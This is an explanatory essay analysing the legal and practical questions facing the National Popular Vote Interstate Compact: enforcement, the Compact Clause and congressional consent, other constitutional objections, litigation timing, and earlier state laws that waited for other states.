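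A Republican who won the popular vote would be much safer. Suppose the Democrat would have won under the old rules by taking every electoral vote in the member states and New Hampshire, again 276. The Republican would have 262 votes from outside the compact and would need only eight from the members. The Democrat would get a majority only if members with at least 266 of the compact's 272 votes broke the promise together.

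Because most of its members are Democratic states, the compact is most at risk from a swing state that Republicans govern. This is unlikely to matter in 2028, when Democrats will still control Wisconsin's government and would have no reason to abandon a Democrat who won the national popular vote. By 2032, Republicans could control the state's government and be bound by a promise that Democrats made.

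The compact has no commission to enforce it and no penalty for breaking it. Other members could sue in the US Supreme Court, as New York did when New Jersey tried to leave their port commission. The Court temporarily blocked that withdrawal while it considered the case, so it can act before a state leaves. The port commission had sued first, but an appeals court dismissed its case because states are immune from such suits, so a commission for the popular vote compact might be of little use in court. The winning candidate could also ask the special three-judge court to correct a governor's certificate.

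An official could break the promise without the state repealing the compact. Wisconsin's election officials might refuse to name the national winner, or its governor might certify the electors of the candidate who carried the state. The compact gives them no choice, and courts regularly order officials to perform such duties. But a court would have only six days to correct a wrong certificate before the electors met. West Virginia could pay its $12,250 late, but electors vote only once, so even a temporary order could decide who became president.

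Delay alone would be less effective. In the first example, if Wisconsin appointed no electors, the total would fall to 528 and a majority to 265, so the Democrat would still win with 266. To change the result, Wisconsin's officials would have to appoint the loser's electors and keep the courts from replacing them.

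## Whether the compact needs the consent of Congress

Under the Constitution's Compact Clause, no state may "enter into any Agreement or Compact with another State" without the consent of Congress. Congress has not consented to the popular vote compact, so the compact is invalid if the clause applies to it. Its promoters maintain that it does not, because the Supreme Court has long read the clause to cover only some agreements between states.

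### How the Supreme Court narrowed the clause

Virginia and Tennessee inherited a dispute over their border. Two surveys had put it in different places, and people living between the lines refused to pay taxes to either state. In 1802 commissioners from both states agreed on a new line midway between the old ones. Virginia's legislature approved it in January 1803, in an act that would take effect only when Tennessee passed "a like law". Tennessee did so that November. More than 85 years later, Virginia sued to recover a strip of land 113 miles long and two to eight miles wide. It argued that the agreement was void because Congress had never expressly consented.

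The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Tennessee in *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893). It held that Congress had implicitly consented to the states' boundary agreement by using the boundary for decades to draw judicial, revenue and election districts. Justice Stephen Field added that many agreements need no consent at all. He saw no reason why two states should have to ask Congress before draining a malarial district on their border. He read the Compact Clause as covering only a combination that increased the states' political power and so might "encroach upon or interfere with the just supremacy of the United States".

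Field did not need this test to decide the case, and he had little history to base it on. The same section of the Constitution bans treaties, alliances and confederations between states outright, but the framers did not explain how these differ from agreements and compacts. Accounts of early practice also conflict. The U.S. Supreme Court has said that Congress never approved a 1785 compact between Virginia and Maryland on fishing and navigation, although nobody questioned its validity. Every Vote Equal, a book by promoters of the National Popular Vote compact, describes a fishing and navigation compact from that year, apparently the same one, as approved by Congress. The Court's account helps the promoters more, because it gives an example of a compact that was accepted without the consent of Congress.

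The Court first applied Field's test in 1976, to another boundary, and two years later to the Multistate Tax Compact, which had created a commission that could audit companies on behalf of its member states. U.S. Steel and other companies facing audits sued in 1972, when the compact had 21 members and no consent from Congress. In *U.S. Steel Corp. v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), the Court upheld the compact by seven votes to two. Justice Lewis Powell accepted that the members might have gained bargaining power over companies by acting together, but he found that they had gained no power in relation to the federal government. Each state could have run the same audits by itself, could reject the commission's rules and could leave whenever it liked.

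Powell also conceded two points that help the popular vote compact's opponents. He agreed that courts must consider an agreement's potential effect on federal supremacy as well as its actual effect, and he wrote that states cannot avoid the clause by passing matching statutes instead of signing a formal agreement.

Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that if states may do together whatever each may do alone, the clause adds nothing to the limits already placed on single states. He thought the framers wanted Congress to make a political judgment about joint action, including whether it would put other states at a disadvantage. Under his approach the popular vote compact would almost certainly need consent, but only one other justice joined him.

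### When matching statutes become a compact

Seven years later the Court considered whether states had made a compact at all. Federal law then barred a bank holding company, a company that owns banks, from buying a bank in another state unless that state's law specifically allowed it. In December 1982 Massachusetts passed a law admitting companies from the other five New England states if their home state gave Massachusetts companies equivalent rights. Connecticut passed a similar law the following June, but companies from New York still could not buy banks in either state.

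When the Federal Reserve Board approved three mergers under these laws, Citicorp of New York and a Connecticut competitor, Northeast Bancorp, objected that the two states had made a compact to exclude outsiders without asking Congress. There was evidence of coordination, including a 1983 resolution in which a caucus of New England legislators called for a regional banking system. Golembe and Kumin, who quoted the resolution, thought the Compact Clause was an obstacle to such laws.

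In *Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that legislators, officials and bankers in Massachusetts and Connecticut had worked together to study and lobby for the two states' banking laws. But the Court had "some doubt" that this amounted to a compact, because several of the usual signs were missing. The states had created no joint body, neither law was conditional on the other state's action, and each legislature could repeal its own law at any time. Most importantly, in the Court's view, neither law required the other state to keep out banks from the rest of the country. Maine admitted banks from everywhere and Rhode Island soon would, yet companies from both could buy banks in Massachusetts and Connecticut.

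The Court found no condition, even though a Connecticut company could buy a Massachusetts bank only if Connecticut offered the same in return. This is probably because Massachusetts had set a rule for which companies to admit, and any New England state could qualify separately. Massachusetts was not waiting for Connecticut or for any fixed group of states. The popular vote compact, by contrast, does not change how any member appoints its electors until enough others have made the same promise.

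The Congressional Research Service's *Interstate Compacts* (2022) lists four signs of a compact, based on the Court's remarks. The table applies them to the banking statutes, the model statute the Amar brothers proposed in 2001, and the popular vote compact.

| Sign of a compact | Banking statutes | Amars' model statute | Popular vote compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joint body | No | No | No |
| One state's action depends on that of others | No | Yes | Yes |
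| Limits on a state's power to repeal | No | No | Yes, for six months |
| States must accept the same obligation | No | Yes | Yes |

Akhil Amar has argued that the popular vote compact is probably not a compact in the constitutional sense, because it creates no new government body and the cooperating states use only powers that each already has. The Congressional Research Service disagreed in 2019. It noted that compacts commonly create a joint body, but that the Supreme Court has never required one. It concluded that the members' mutual promises and the limit on withdrawal appear to be enough to make the agreement a compact.

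The border case supports that conclusion. Virginia's act of 1803 was conditional on action by one other state, and no permanent commission administered the boundary. Field wrote that a legislature's declaration becomes an agreement when it depends on a similar declaration by the other state, and he treated the two acts as a compact. The promoters of the popular vote compact can hardly argue that theirs is not an agreement, because they need it to be a contract to hold members to the withdrawal freeze.

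The Amars' version is harder to classify, since any state could repeal it before any election. The Interstate Commission for Juveniles' *Interstate Compacts are Formal Agreements Between States* cites *Northeast Bancorp* for the rule that states generally have no enforceable contract if each can change the arrangement alone. But the Compact Clause covers agreements as well as compacts, and the Supreme Court tested the Multistate Tax Compact under it even though members were free to leave. A legislature that drops the limits on repeal therefore has a stronger argument that it doesn't need consent, but the clause may still apply if its law takes effect only after other states take on the same duty.

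*Northeast Bancorp* did not settle that point, because the justices found the statutes valid even if they were a compact. Congress had authorised state laws of this kind, so the statutes could not infringe federal supremacy, and the Court did not see how they increased New England's political power at the expense of other states. The popular vote compact has no similar act of Congress behind it, so its members would have to rely on the power over electors that the Constitution gives state legislatures.

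### The House's power to elect a president

When the House of Representatives has to elect the president, it chooses among the top three candidates, and each state's delegation casts one vote. The House has elected the president twice, after the elections of 1800 and 1824. Suppose that three candidates receive 36, 34 and 30 percent of the national vote and win 220, 200 and 118 electors. Today the House would choose among them. Under the compact, the candidate with 36 percent would receive at least 270 electoral votes and become president. The House would have a role only in rare cases, such as an exact tie in the national vote.

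Opponents argue that the compact would therefore take a power away from a branch of the federal government. Powell's concession about potential effects helps them, because the House's power is only potential in nearly every election. Because choosing a president is plainly more political than auditing a steel company, they can also cite Chief Justice John Marshall, who remarked in 1833 that compacts between states "for political purposes" could scarcely avoid interfering with the Constitution's general purpose.

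In 2019 the Congressional Research Service considered the House argument and called the loss "arguably hypothetical and de minimis", meaning too small to matter legally. It added that no case settles whether such a loss would require consent.

However, the House has never been entitled to a deadlock in the Electoral College. It chooses a president only if no candidate wins a majority of the electors that the states appoint, and the states have made this less likely before without asking Congress. When they adopted winner-take-all in the early nineteenth century, they made it harder for third candidates to win electors. National Popular Vote offers a weaker example. It points out that in 1911 Congress gave the House an odd number of seats, which kept the total number of electors odd until 1961 and ruled out a tie between two candidates. But a third candidate could still have prevented a majority,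 as happened in 1824.

Supporters have a better argument in the text of the Constitution. The Sightline Institute, a Seattle think tank, notes that Congress may override the states' rules for electing its own members but has no such power over how states appoint presidential electors. The compact's member states would therefore be acting within a power the Constitution leaves to them. Hannah Langsam, writing for a New York University law journal, concludes that the compact needs no consent because it would not increase the states' power by reducing the federal government's. Brody (2013), in *Circumventing the Electoral College*, also argues that the compact does not violate the Compact Clause.

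White's dissent suggests that it matters whether states act together. The states adopted winner-take-all separately, and no state could guarantee that the House would never choose a president. States with 270 electoral votes can come close to guaranteeing it if they act together. That difference is real, but the majority in *U.S. Steel* asked whether a compact gave its members powers they would otherwise lack, and each member of the popular vote compact can already appoint its electors based on the national popular vote. A court that follows *U.S. Steel* would probably reject the argument about the House.

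### What non-members lose

Opponents have a stronger argument when they say that the compact harms other states. In *Florida v. Georgia* (1855), Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that the clause was meant "to guard the rights and interests of the other States". A unanimous Court repeated the idea in *Texas v. New Mexico* (2018). Jipping overstates the 2018 statement by presenting it as a holding. The justices were deciding whether the federal government could pursue its own claims under a Rio Grande compact that Congress had approved in 1939. Taney's case was about whether the attorney general could take part in a boundary dispute. Neither case required the Court to decide whether an agreement needed consent.

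It is difficult to argue that only federal power matters, because *U.S. Steel* and *Northeast Bancorp* both considered the interests of other states before finding no harm to them. The Library of Congress also describes those interests as an important part of the inquiry.

In a 2007 article in the *Election Law Journal*, Derek Muller argued that non-members would keep the right to appoint electors, but that the right would no longer have any practical effect once the members could decide the election by themselves. State of Elections, a William & Mary blog that defends the compact, counts this among the particularly compelling arguments on the other side.

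One answer is that states with a majority of the electoral votes already decide every election. Jipping replies that nobody knows beforehand which states those will be. George W. Bush in 2000 and Donald Trump in 2016 each won 30 states, but not the same 30. The compact would fix the deciding group in advance, and Jipping compares it to a cartel. D'Angelo (2026) argues in *Federalist Foundations* that Americans choose a president as citizens of their states, each of which acts as a partly sovereign body. If he is right, fixing the group in advance would be a serious injury, because counting a Texan's vote in a national total does not compensate Texas for losing its say as a state.

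A more extreme agreement shows why the clause should protect other states. Suppose the twelve largest states, with 281 electoral votes, promised all of them to the candidate with the most votes in those twelve states. Each could instruct its electors that way on its own, and the federal government would lose no more power than it would under the popular vote compact. But voters in the other 38 states and the District of Columbia would have no influence over who became president. If the clause protected only federal power, the twelve states could do this without asking Congress. The framers worried about states combining against one another, and it is hard to believe they would have allowed this.

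The popular vote compact would not exclude anyone in this way, since it counts every state's voters equally. Jennifer Hendricks, a law professor who debated Muller in the same journal, argues that non-members would lose no power, because they could still appoint electors however they chose and Congress would still count their votes. On this view, Texas has a right to its 40 electors but no right to have other states appoint theirs in a way that leaves Texas's electors decisive.

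National Popular Vote cites a 1966 lawsuit in support. Delaware and eleven other states complained to the Supreme Court that winner-take-all in New York and other large states diminished their influence, and the Court declined to hear the case. This is weak evidence, because the justices did not rule on the complaint and New York had not made an agreement with anyone. *U.S. Steel* offers better support. The companies in that case claimed that the tax compact put pressure on other states to join, and the Court answered that one state's policies often put pressure on its neighbours without infringing their sovereignty.

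How much influence a state would lose depends on how one measures it. Texas has 7.4 percent of the electors and cast about 7.3 percent of the votes in 2024, so its share of the decision would barely change under a national count. Wyoming has 0.56 percent of the electors but cast about 0.17 percent of the votes, so its share would fall by more than two-thirds. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service reported that some scholars saw this kind of loss as a reason for Congress to have a say. Small members such as Vermont would also lose influence, but they chose to join, whereas Wyoming would lose it because of other states' decisions.

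The two sides disagree about whether the clause protects a state's legal power to appoint electors or its practical influence on the result. The precedents favor the first reading, under which non-members lose nothing. However, those cases concerned taxes and banks, and the other states had lost little or no influence of any kind, so a court could distinguish them without overruling anything. The members have the stronger argument under existing cases, but it is not strong enough for a legislature to treat the question as settled. In its 2019 report, the Congressional Research Service called the debate over non-members unresolved and expected considerable litigation if the compact took effect.

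### How Congress could consent

Congress usually consents to a compact by passing an act or joint resolution, which needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature. If Congress passed one before the 2028 election, it would go to Donald Trump, whose term ends in January 2029. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, the same share needed to propose a constitutional amendment.

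According to the Congressional Research Service in 2022, Congress may consent before or after the states reach agreement, and it may set an end date or attach conditions appropriate to the subject. It could therefore approve the popular vote compact while the members have only 222 electoral votes, and settle the question of consent before an election depended on it. It could also require members to accept a national recount procedure or a common rule for reporting ranked-choice results. Consent would give the compact the force of federal law, which would make it much harder for a member to leave during the withdrawal freeze.

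Late consent from Congress would be less useful if states had already left the compact. In *Virginia v. West Virginia* (1871), the Supreme Court decided a dispute over two counties that Virginia had agreed to transfer to West Virginia. Virginia withdrew its agreement before Congress approved the transfer by resolution. The majority ruled for West Virginia because it found that Congress had already consented implicitly when it admitted the new state to the Union. Justice Davis dissented, joined by Field and one other justice. He accepted that Congress could consent at any time, but argued that both states still had to be in agreement when it did. If he was right, a vote in Congress in 2030 could not bind a state that had repealed the popular vote compact in 2029.

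Implied consent is unlikely to protect the compact from a legal challenge in its first election. Supporters might argue that Congress had consented if it counted the members' electoral votes in January 2029 without objection. But in *Virginia v. Tennessee* the U.S. Supreme Court relied on decades of federal legislation that treated the states' border as valid, and Justice Field doubted that a single instance would have been enough. The losing candidate would also sue well before January, when Congress would not yet have done anything to imply consent.

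Ian Drake, a political scientist at Montclair State University, argues that Congress could not make the compact valid even by voting for it, because the compact would change the constitutional method of electing a president, which only an amendment can do. Congress cannot authorise by consent what the rest of the Constitution forbids. But if the states' power over electors already allows each of them to follow the national vote, Congress would only be lifting the ban on doing so by agreement. Drake's objection therefore depends on whether the states have that power. If they do not, the compact would fail even if Congress consented.

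National Popular Vote maintains that the compact needs no consent but plans to seek it anyway, since litigation over the question could delay the compact. Seeking consent would not concede that it is required. Supporters of the Multistate Tax Compact introduced bills for consent twelve times, and none reached a vote. In *U.S. Steel*, Justice White took this history as evidence that Congress was reluctant to approve the tax compact, but the Supreme Court majority gave it no weight. If Congress voted to refuse consent to the popular vote compact, judges would find that harder to ignore.

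## Other constitutional objections and when a court could rule

Congress's consent would not end the legal dispute over the compact. In *The Framers’ Inadvertent Gift*, Morley (2021), a law professor at Florida State University, concludes that the compact probably does not need that consent under the Supreme Court's current test, but that it is unconstitutional for other reasons, even if Congress approves it. His main objections concern the limits on a legislature's power over electors and the equal treatment of voters.

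### Can a state appoint electors based on votes cast elsewhere?

Article II of the Constitution has each state appoint its electors "in such Manner as the Legislature thereof may direct". Those words do not limit the legislature to basing its choice on votes cast inside the state. National Popular Vote argues that the framers deliberately gave this power to the states so that a president with a compliant Congress could not change the election rules to stay in office.

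The leading case, *McPherson v. Blacker*, began in Michigan, where the legislature passed the Miner Law in 1891. Under that law, voters would choose most electors by congressional district instead of statewide. On 2 May 1892, Republican nominees for elector sued Michigan's secretary of state, Robert Blacker, asking the Michigan Supreme Court to order a statewide election under the old law. They lost. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed that decision on 17 October, holding that state legislatures have exclusive power to direct how electors are appointed. Chief Justice Fuller added that the Constitution does not require a popular vote for electors.

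Supporters of the compact reason that if a legislature may choose the electors itself, it may also choose them according to the national vote. *McPherson* does not quite settle this, because the Miner Law counted only votes cast in Michigan. The opinion also rests on a long account of early elections, which the law review article *Gaping Gaps in the History of the Independent State Legislature Doctrine* disputes.

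Both supporters and opponents of the compact can quote *Chiafalo v. Washington* (2020), a case on whether electors must keep their pledges. Three Washington electors pledged to Hillary Clinton had voted for Colin Powell in 2016, and the state fined them. In a brief, the law professor Edward Foley described the questions as whether electors have a right to vote independently and whether states may punish them. The Court ruled for the state. Justice Elena Kagan described the states' power over electors as far-reaching, which helps the compact, but she noted that other parts of the Constitution, including equal protection, can limit it. She ended by approving of a state telling its electors that they have no ground for "reversing the vote of millions of its citizens".

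Opponents can argue that the compact would sometimes do that. But Kagan was describing what electors may not do against the legislature's orders, and she did not have to decide what the legislature may order.

Norman Williams of Willamette University makes the fullest historical argument against the compact in *Why the National Popular Vote Compact is Unconstitutional* (2012). He points out that the framers rejected a direct popular election and that no state has ever appointed its electors based on votes cast outside it. He concludes that Article II gives legislatures less freedom than its words suggest. In his view, a state must choose electors who reflect the wishes of its own voters, so even a state acting alone could not follow the national vote.

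In a November 2026 interview with NPR, a Willamette constitutional law professor said that only a constitutional amendment could deal with the legal and practical problems of a national vote. NPR called him Norman Miller but probably got his surname wrong. Norman Williams teaches constitutional and election law at Willamette and has written widely on presidential elections (Willamette University, *Norman Williams*), and he has long made the same case for an amendment.

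Vikram Amar, one of the brothers who proposed the 2001 model statute, replied to Williams in UC Davis School of Law's *(Unpersuasive) Challenges to the National Popular Vote Plan*. He argued that a new practice isn't unconstitutional just because it is new, since political parties and ballots that name presidential candidates instead of electors were once new. The framers had several reasons for rejecting a national election. Some thought voters would know too little about candidates from other states, or would back a local favourite. Southern delegates feared that the more numerous Northern voters would threaten slavery. Amar's main point is that the framers declined to impose a national vote on the states, which is different from forbidding the states to adopt one.

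Amar's argument is stronger than Williams's. Williams needs historical practice to narrow the meaning of the text, but in *Chiafalo*, Kagan used it to support a broad reading of the states' power. *Chiafalo* did later weaken one of Amar's supporting arguments. He had written that no state law could fully guarantee a popular-vote winner because electors were free agents, but the decision allowed states to bind them.

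Two other law professors, Daniel Lowenstein and Mark Scarberry, object that a state must appoint its electors itself and cannot give outsiders a part in it. State of Elections quotes Amar's answer that each member state makes its own policy choice about what to look for in a president, and may change its mind before a later election. Morley asks whether a legislature could even award its electors by coin flip or by a vote of the UN General Assembly. Some scholars reply that courts can tell a defensible criterion from an irrational one. Support among American voters is easy to defend as a criterion for choosing an American president.

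Morley accepts that a single legislature may choose its electors by any criterion. He objects to an agreement among states with a majority of the electors, because he thinks it would destroy the balance between large and small states that the framers built into the Electoral College. His objection is close to the Compact Clause objection about non-members, but Congress could not remove this one by consenting to the compact.

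He also argues that the withdrawal freeze is invalid, and that it is so central to the compact that the whole agreement is invalid too. In most member states, he would have to overcome the compact's severability clause.

### Residents' votes and state constitutions

Morley also objects to the use of outside votes on voting-rights grounds. The Supreme Court has held that officials violate a person's right to vote if they dilute that person's vote with improper ballots, for example by stuffing the ballot box. State constitutions, such as Virginia's, generally let only residents vote in the state's elections. Morley argues that if Virginia appoints its electors according to votes from Texas and Ohio, it dilutes Virginians' votes with those of people who had no right to vote there.

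The precedents Morley relies on involved votes that nobody had a right to cast or that officials had falsified. The Texas and Ohio votes would be lawful where people cast them, and Virginia would use them only to identify the national winner. The argument is also weaker in some states. By his own account, the constitutions of Maine and Massachusetts do not appear to say who may vote for president, and Arizona's leaves the matter to the legislature.

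Colorado's constitution raises a more specific problem because it requires the legislature to provide that electors "shall be chosen by direct vote of the people" (quoted in *National Popular Vote Violates the Colorado Constitution*, 2020). In a state constitution, "the people" most naturally means the people of that state, though supporters could say that Coloradans would still vote and that the national total is also a direct vote of the people.

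A court would then have to decide whether a state constitution can limit a power that the US Constitution gives to the legislature. Broad language in *McPherson* suggests that it cannot. In *Moore v. Harper* (2023), however, the Supreme Court held that state constitutions bind legislatures when they set rules for congressional elections. If the same is true of presidential elections, the compact could lose Colorado and its ten electoral votes even if it survived every federal objection.

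### One total from 51 sets of rules

The equal protection objection comes from *Bush v. Gore*, the 2000 decision that stopped the Florida recount. Election officials there had to judge what voters intended on imperfectly marked ballots, and their standards differed between counties and sometimes within the same county. The Supreme Court held that once a state lets people vote for president, it may not "value one person's vote over that of another" through arbitrary differences in treatment.

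Morley argues that the compact would turn the country into a single electorate but treat its voters unequally. States have different rules on voter identification, postal ballots, incomplete ballots, recounts and voting by people with felony convictions. He compares the result to an election for governor in which people in northern Maine could rank the candidates and people in southern Maine could not. Under the compact, Maine voters would have the same advantage over Pennsylvania voters because Maine uses ranked ballots.

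Votebeat reports that the compact's supporters answer with the text of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deny equal protection to "any person within its jurisdiction". Maine does not owe this duty to Pennsylvanians because it does not govern them, and Pennsylvania has no control over Maine's ballots. This answer is good but incomplete, because a Pennsylvania voter is within Pennsylvania's jurisdiction and could object that the state chose to appoint its own electors using a total that gives Maine voters an advantage.

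Even so, the objection would require the Court to extend *Bush v. Gore* considerably. A single state court oversaw the Florida recount and could have set one standard for every county, whereas no member of the compact could set a standard for the other states. The justices also tried to limit their ruling to that kind of recount. Morley notes that lower courts have applied it more widely, but the two appeals court cases he cites concerned unequal treatment within Ohio.

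If the Court extended the principle between states, the members could not solve the problem themselves. Morley thinks the members would still violate equal protection if even a few non-members kept materially different election laws, because those states' votes would count toward the national total. Congress could remove many of the differences by legislating for presidential elections, though its power to decide who may vote is less certain.

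The compact would most resemble the facts of *Bush v. Gore* in a recount. In Harvard Law Review's *The Danger of the National Popular Vote Compact* (2019), Williams thinks that if the national result were close and only some states recounted their ballots, this would be unconstitutional for the same reason that Florida's uneven recount was. Supporters could again reply that each state would be following its own law. But a losing candidate's argument would be unusually easy to explain, since identical ballots might count in a state that held a recount and not in one that didn't. Morley cites law professor Bradley Smith's calculation that a national popular vote would have required recounts in at least six elections since 1880.

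### The Voting Rights Act

In 2008 David Gringer, then a law student at Columbia, argued that the compact would violate two sections of the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Section 5 required certain states and counties with a history of discrimination to get federal approval before changing their election rules. Section 2 forbids voting practices that discriminate by race, including some that dilute a minority's votes.

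The Section 5 objection no longer has practical force. California needed approval to join the compact because the section covered some of its counties, and in 2012 the Justice Department declined to challenge the state's entry. The next year, in *Shelby County v. Holder*, the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places the section covered, so no state now needs approval under it.

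The Section 2 argument does not depend on that formula. If a minority group casts 30 percent of a state's votes but 12 percent of the votes nationwide, following the national result would reduce the group's share of the vote that decides the state's electors. According to the Congressional Research Service, National Popular Vote answers that the compact is "entirely consistent with the goal of the Voting Rights Act" because it would make every vote for president equal.

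That answer addresses the act's purpose more than its legal test, but the dilution argument is also one-sided. A Black voter in Alabama who supports a Democrat now has almost no chance of helping to choose an elector, but under the compact that person's vote would count toward the national total. Another article Morley cites, from 1996, argued that winner-take-all violates Section 2. A court would have to consider the group's influence over the presidency as a whole, and a national count could well increase that influence.

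### Who could sue

Josh Douglas, an election law professor at the University of Kentucky, told Votebeat in November 2026 that "everyone agrees that it will end up in litigation" if enough states join the compact. He expected the case to reach the Supreme Court, called it close, and thought the outcome was very hard to predict.

The compact would be difficult to challenge in federal court before it takes effect. A federal court can decide a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury or is about to. Colorado, Minnesota and Virginia still appoint their electors under their old rules, so a voter there would struggle to show that joining the compact has harmed them. A court would probably also call the dispute unripe, meaning that it depends on events that may never happen. This helps explain why scholars are still debating questions they were raising when Maryland joined in 2007.

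Once the members have 270 electoral votes, a presidential candidate would be the strongest plaintiff. In *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026), the Supreme Court held that a candidate may challenge the rules for counting votes in his own election. Candidates for elector could also sue, as they did in *McPherson*, because the compact would decide which party's slate took office. Either kind of candidate could sue in federal district court or in a member state's courts, and the Supreme Court could review the federal questions in either case.

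Individual voters would find some claims easier to bring than others, at least in federal court, where they must allege a personal injury. A Pennsylvania voter could meet that requirement by alleging unequal treatment, but not by alleging only that the legislature exceeded Article II. The Supreme Court dismissed a similar complaint from Colorado voters in *Lance v. Coffman* (2007) because they had no more at stake than any other citizen.

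A non-member state could try to sue the members in the Supreme Court, which hears disputes between states. Texas tried to sue other states this way in December 2020, with the support of seventeen states, to challenge the elections in Pennsylvania and three other states that Joe Biden had won. The Court refused to hear the case because Texas had no legally recognised interest in how another state conducts its elections. If Texas sued over the compact, it could claim a different injury, that an agreement among other states had made its 40 electors irrelevant. The Court might still find no injury, for the same reasons that the compact's supporters give under the Compact Clause.

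State courts follow their own rules about who may sue, so a claim under a state constitution might come sooner. A Colorado voter could sue under that state's "direct vote" provision. In Minnesota, where the compact passed as part of a much larger bill, opponents could invoke the state's rule that a law may have only one subject. But even a sympathetic state judge might see no reason to rule on a law that was not yet affecting an election.

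### A ruling before or after July 20, 2028

Suppose Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin and Nevada all pass the compact in 2027, and Michigan's law is the last to take effect, on 30 March 2028. A lawsuit filed that day would have 16 weeks before the 20 July test. The Supreme Court can move that fast. In 2024 it reversed Colorado's decision to keep Donald Trump off the ballot 76 days after the ruling of Colorado's highest court, though that count leaves out the earlier stages of the case. *McPherson* took 168 days from the first petition to the final judgment. At that pace, a case filed on 30 March would end on 14 September, after the test but almost eight weeks before the election.

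Opponents could try to sue earlier, once Michigan's governor had signed the bill, by arguing that the compact was certain to take effect. The member states would reply that any of them could still repeal the law before July 20. If a judge agreed with the states and waited until then, only 110 days would remain before Election Day.

Michigan could also get an early answer, because its constitution allows the governor or either legislative chamber to ask the state Supreme Court for an opinion on a law that has passed but not yet taken effect. A law passed in 2027 would leave several months for this. The opinion would be only advisory and could not settle the federal questions for other states.

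A ruling against the compact before July 20 would cause the least disruption. The members would appoint their electors under their existing laws, and the candidates would have time to go back to campaigning in the swing states. A ruling between July 20 and Election Day would disrupt campaigns that had planned for a national vote. Federal courts are reluctant to change election rules shortly before people vote, which would give the members an argument for delay. Opponents could reply that striking down the compact would change only how states used the results, not the ballots or how people filled them in.

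After the election, a court ruling could decide who becomes president. If the same four states had joined and people voted as they did in 2016, the compact would elect the Democrat. If a court then struck down the compact and restored winner-take-all, the Republican would become president. The court would have 36 days between the election and the deadline for governors to certify their electors. The Supreme Court decided *Bush v. Gore* 35 days after the 2000 election.

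Williams thinks such a case would throw the country into turmoil, with more partisan anger than in 2000. Judges could discourage it by refusing to hear a challenge that the plaintiff could have brought months earlier. Candidates would still have some reason to wait, because they might not know until the votes were in whether the compact had helped or hurt them.

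## Other American laws that wait for other states

The popular vote compact has been gaining members for nineteen years but has never governed an election, so its history cannot show how conditional laws usually turn out. American legislatures have also passed laws on taxes, food labels, clocks and congressional districts that wait for other states. One of these took effect soon after it was drafted, but most of the others never took effect.

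### Seven states and a tax commission

The Multistate Tax Compact, completed in 1966, was to take effect once any seven states had enacted it. The New Mexico Legislature was among those that passed it in 1967, and the compact took effect on 4 August that year, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *U.S. Steel*. The Court upheld it even though Congress had not consented.

States had reason to hurry because in 1965 a congressional subcommittee had recommended uniform federal rules for taxing companies that operate in several states, which would have limited the states' powers. State officials hoped that their own system would make federal rules unnecessary.

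Joining also committed a state to little, because it could keep its own tax formula and leave at any time. Any seven states could bring the compact into force, so no single state could block it.

The compact reached its threshold quickly partly because it required little of its members. Those easy terms were also one reason California's highest court later found that the compact was not a binding contract.

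### Food labels in the northeast

In June 2013 Connecticut became the first state to pass a general law requiring labels on genetically modified food. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Genetically-Engineered Food* (2013) required labelling to begin on the next 1 October after the state's consumer protection commissioner recognised that two conditions were met. Four other states, including at least one bordering Connecticut, had to enact consistent laws. The northeastern states with such laws also had to have a combined population of more than 20 million, by the 2010 census.

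The law counted eight other states as northeastern, and the Connecticut General Assembly's official summary lists their populations. Six of them had 19.66 million people combined, short of the required 20 million, so the law could not take effect unless New York or Pennsylvania also acted. New York nearly met the population requirement by itself, and together with Vermont, the smallest of the eight, it would have exceeded the requirement by 3,843 people.

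Connecticut's leaders explained the condition by the state's small population of 3.6 million, and Governor Dannel Malloy said the law would protect small businesses from liability that could put them at a competitive disadvantage, Medical Xpress (2013) reported. According to Vermont Public's *Vermont on Course to Be First to Require GMO Labels* (2014), Connecticut and Maine also wanted other states to share the legal costs if food companies sued. International Business Times' *‘Army of Lobbyists’ Led By Monsanto Helped Neuter GMO Labeling Law* attributes the conditions partly to industry lobbyists, who helped persuade legislators to add them. These accounts could all be true, since the same condition can reassure small businesses and suit companies that hope the law never takes effect.

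Maine's legislature passed a similar law the same year. According to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Maine House Approves GMO Labeling Bill Amendment*, the original bill would have taken effect once five other states anywhere in the country, or any group of states with 20 million people, had acted. The amended version, the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Protect Maine Food Consumers' Right To Know*, instead required at least five contiguous states, including Maine, to adopt mandatory labelling. It would be repealed automatically on 1 January 2018 if the state's agriculture commissioner had not certified by then that this condition had been met.

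The change gave New Hampshire a veto, because it is the only state that borders Maine. In January 2014 New Hampshire's House rejected its own labelling bill by 185 votes to 162. A committee had already voted 12 to 8 against an amendment that, among other things, would have made the bill wait for four other northeastern states, according to the National Agricultural Law Center (2013). Waiting would not have answered the main objection, which applied however many states required labels. Opponents argued that federal regulators had not required labels because they considered the foods safe, as reported in Associated Press' *House rejects genetically modified foods labeling*.

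In 2013, Vermont's House also passed a GMO labeling bill that would have waited for other states, but the Senate removed the condition the following spring, according to Vermont Public's *GMO Labeling Bill Moves to Full Senate* (2014). Dick Sears, who chaired the Senate's judiciary committee, told Vermont Public that the bill was defensible in court and that relying on other states was "not in our best interest". Vermont enacted the law in 2014 without any condition.

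Connecticut, Maine and Vermont had now all passed labelling laws. If New Hampshire and Massachusetts had followed, Maine would have had its five contiguous states, and its law would have taken effect. Connecticut would also have had four other states, including a neighbour, but those four had only 9.8 million people, less than half of what Connecticut required, so its law would not have taken effect. This mismatch was possible because each legislature had written its own threshold. Members of the popular vote compact avoid the problem by enacting the same one.

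Vermont's law took effect on 1 July 2016, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 114-403*. Four weeks later, on 29 July, the U.S. Congress' *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2016) became law and barred states from keeping their own requirements for labelling genetically engineered food. The ban applied at once, although the Department of Agriculture had two years to write a national standard.

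Connecticut's law had no deadline, but after three years only two of the four states it needed had joined, and Congress had by then forbidden the labels it would have required. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Applicability of Genetically-Engineered Food Labeling Requirements* (2015) had exempted non-alcoholic malt beverages from the labelling requirement, although the requirement was not in force. In Maine, a bill to remove both the condition and the expiry date did not become law. According to an official note in the Maine Legislature's *Genetically Engineered Products* (2024), the labelling chapter never took effect and the act expired on schedule.

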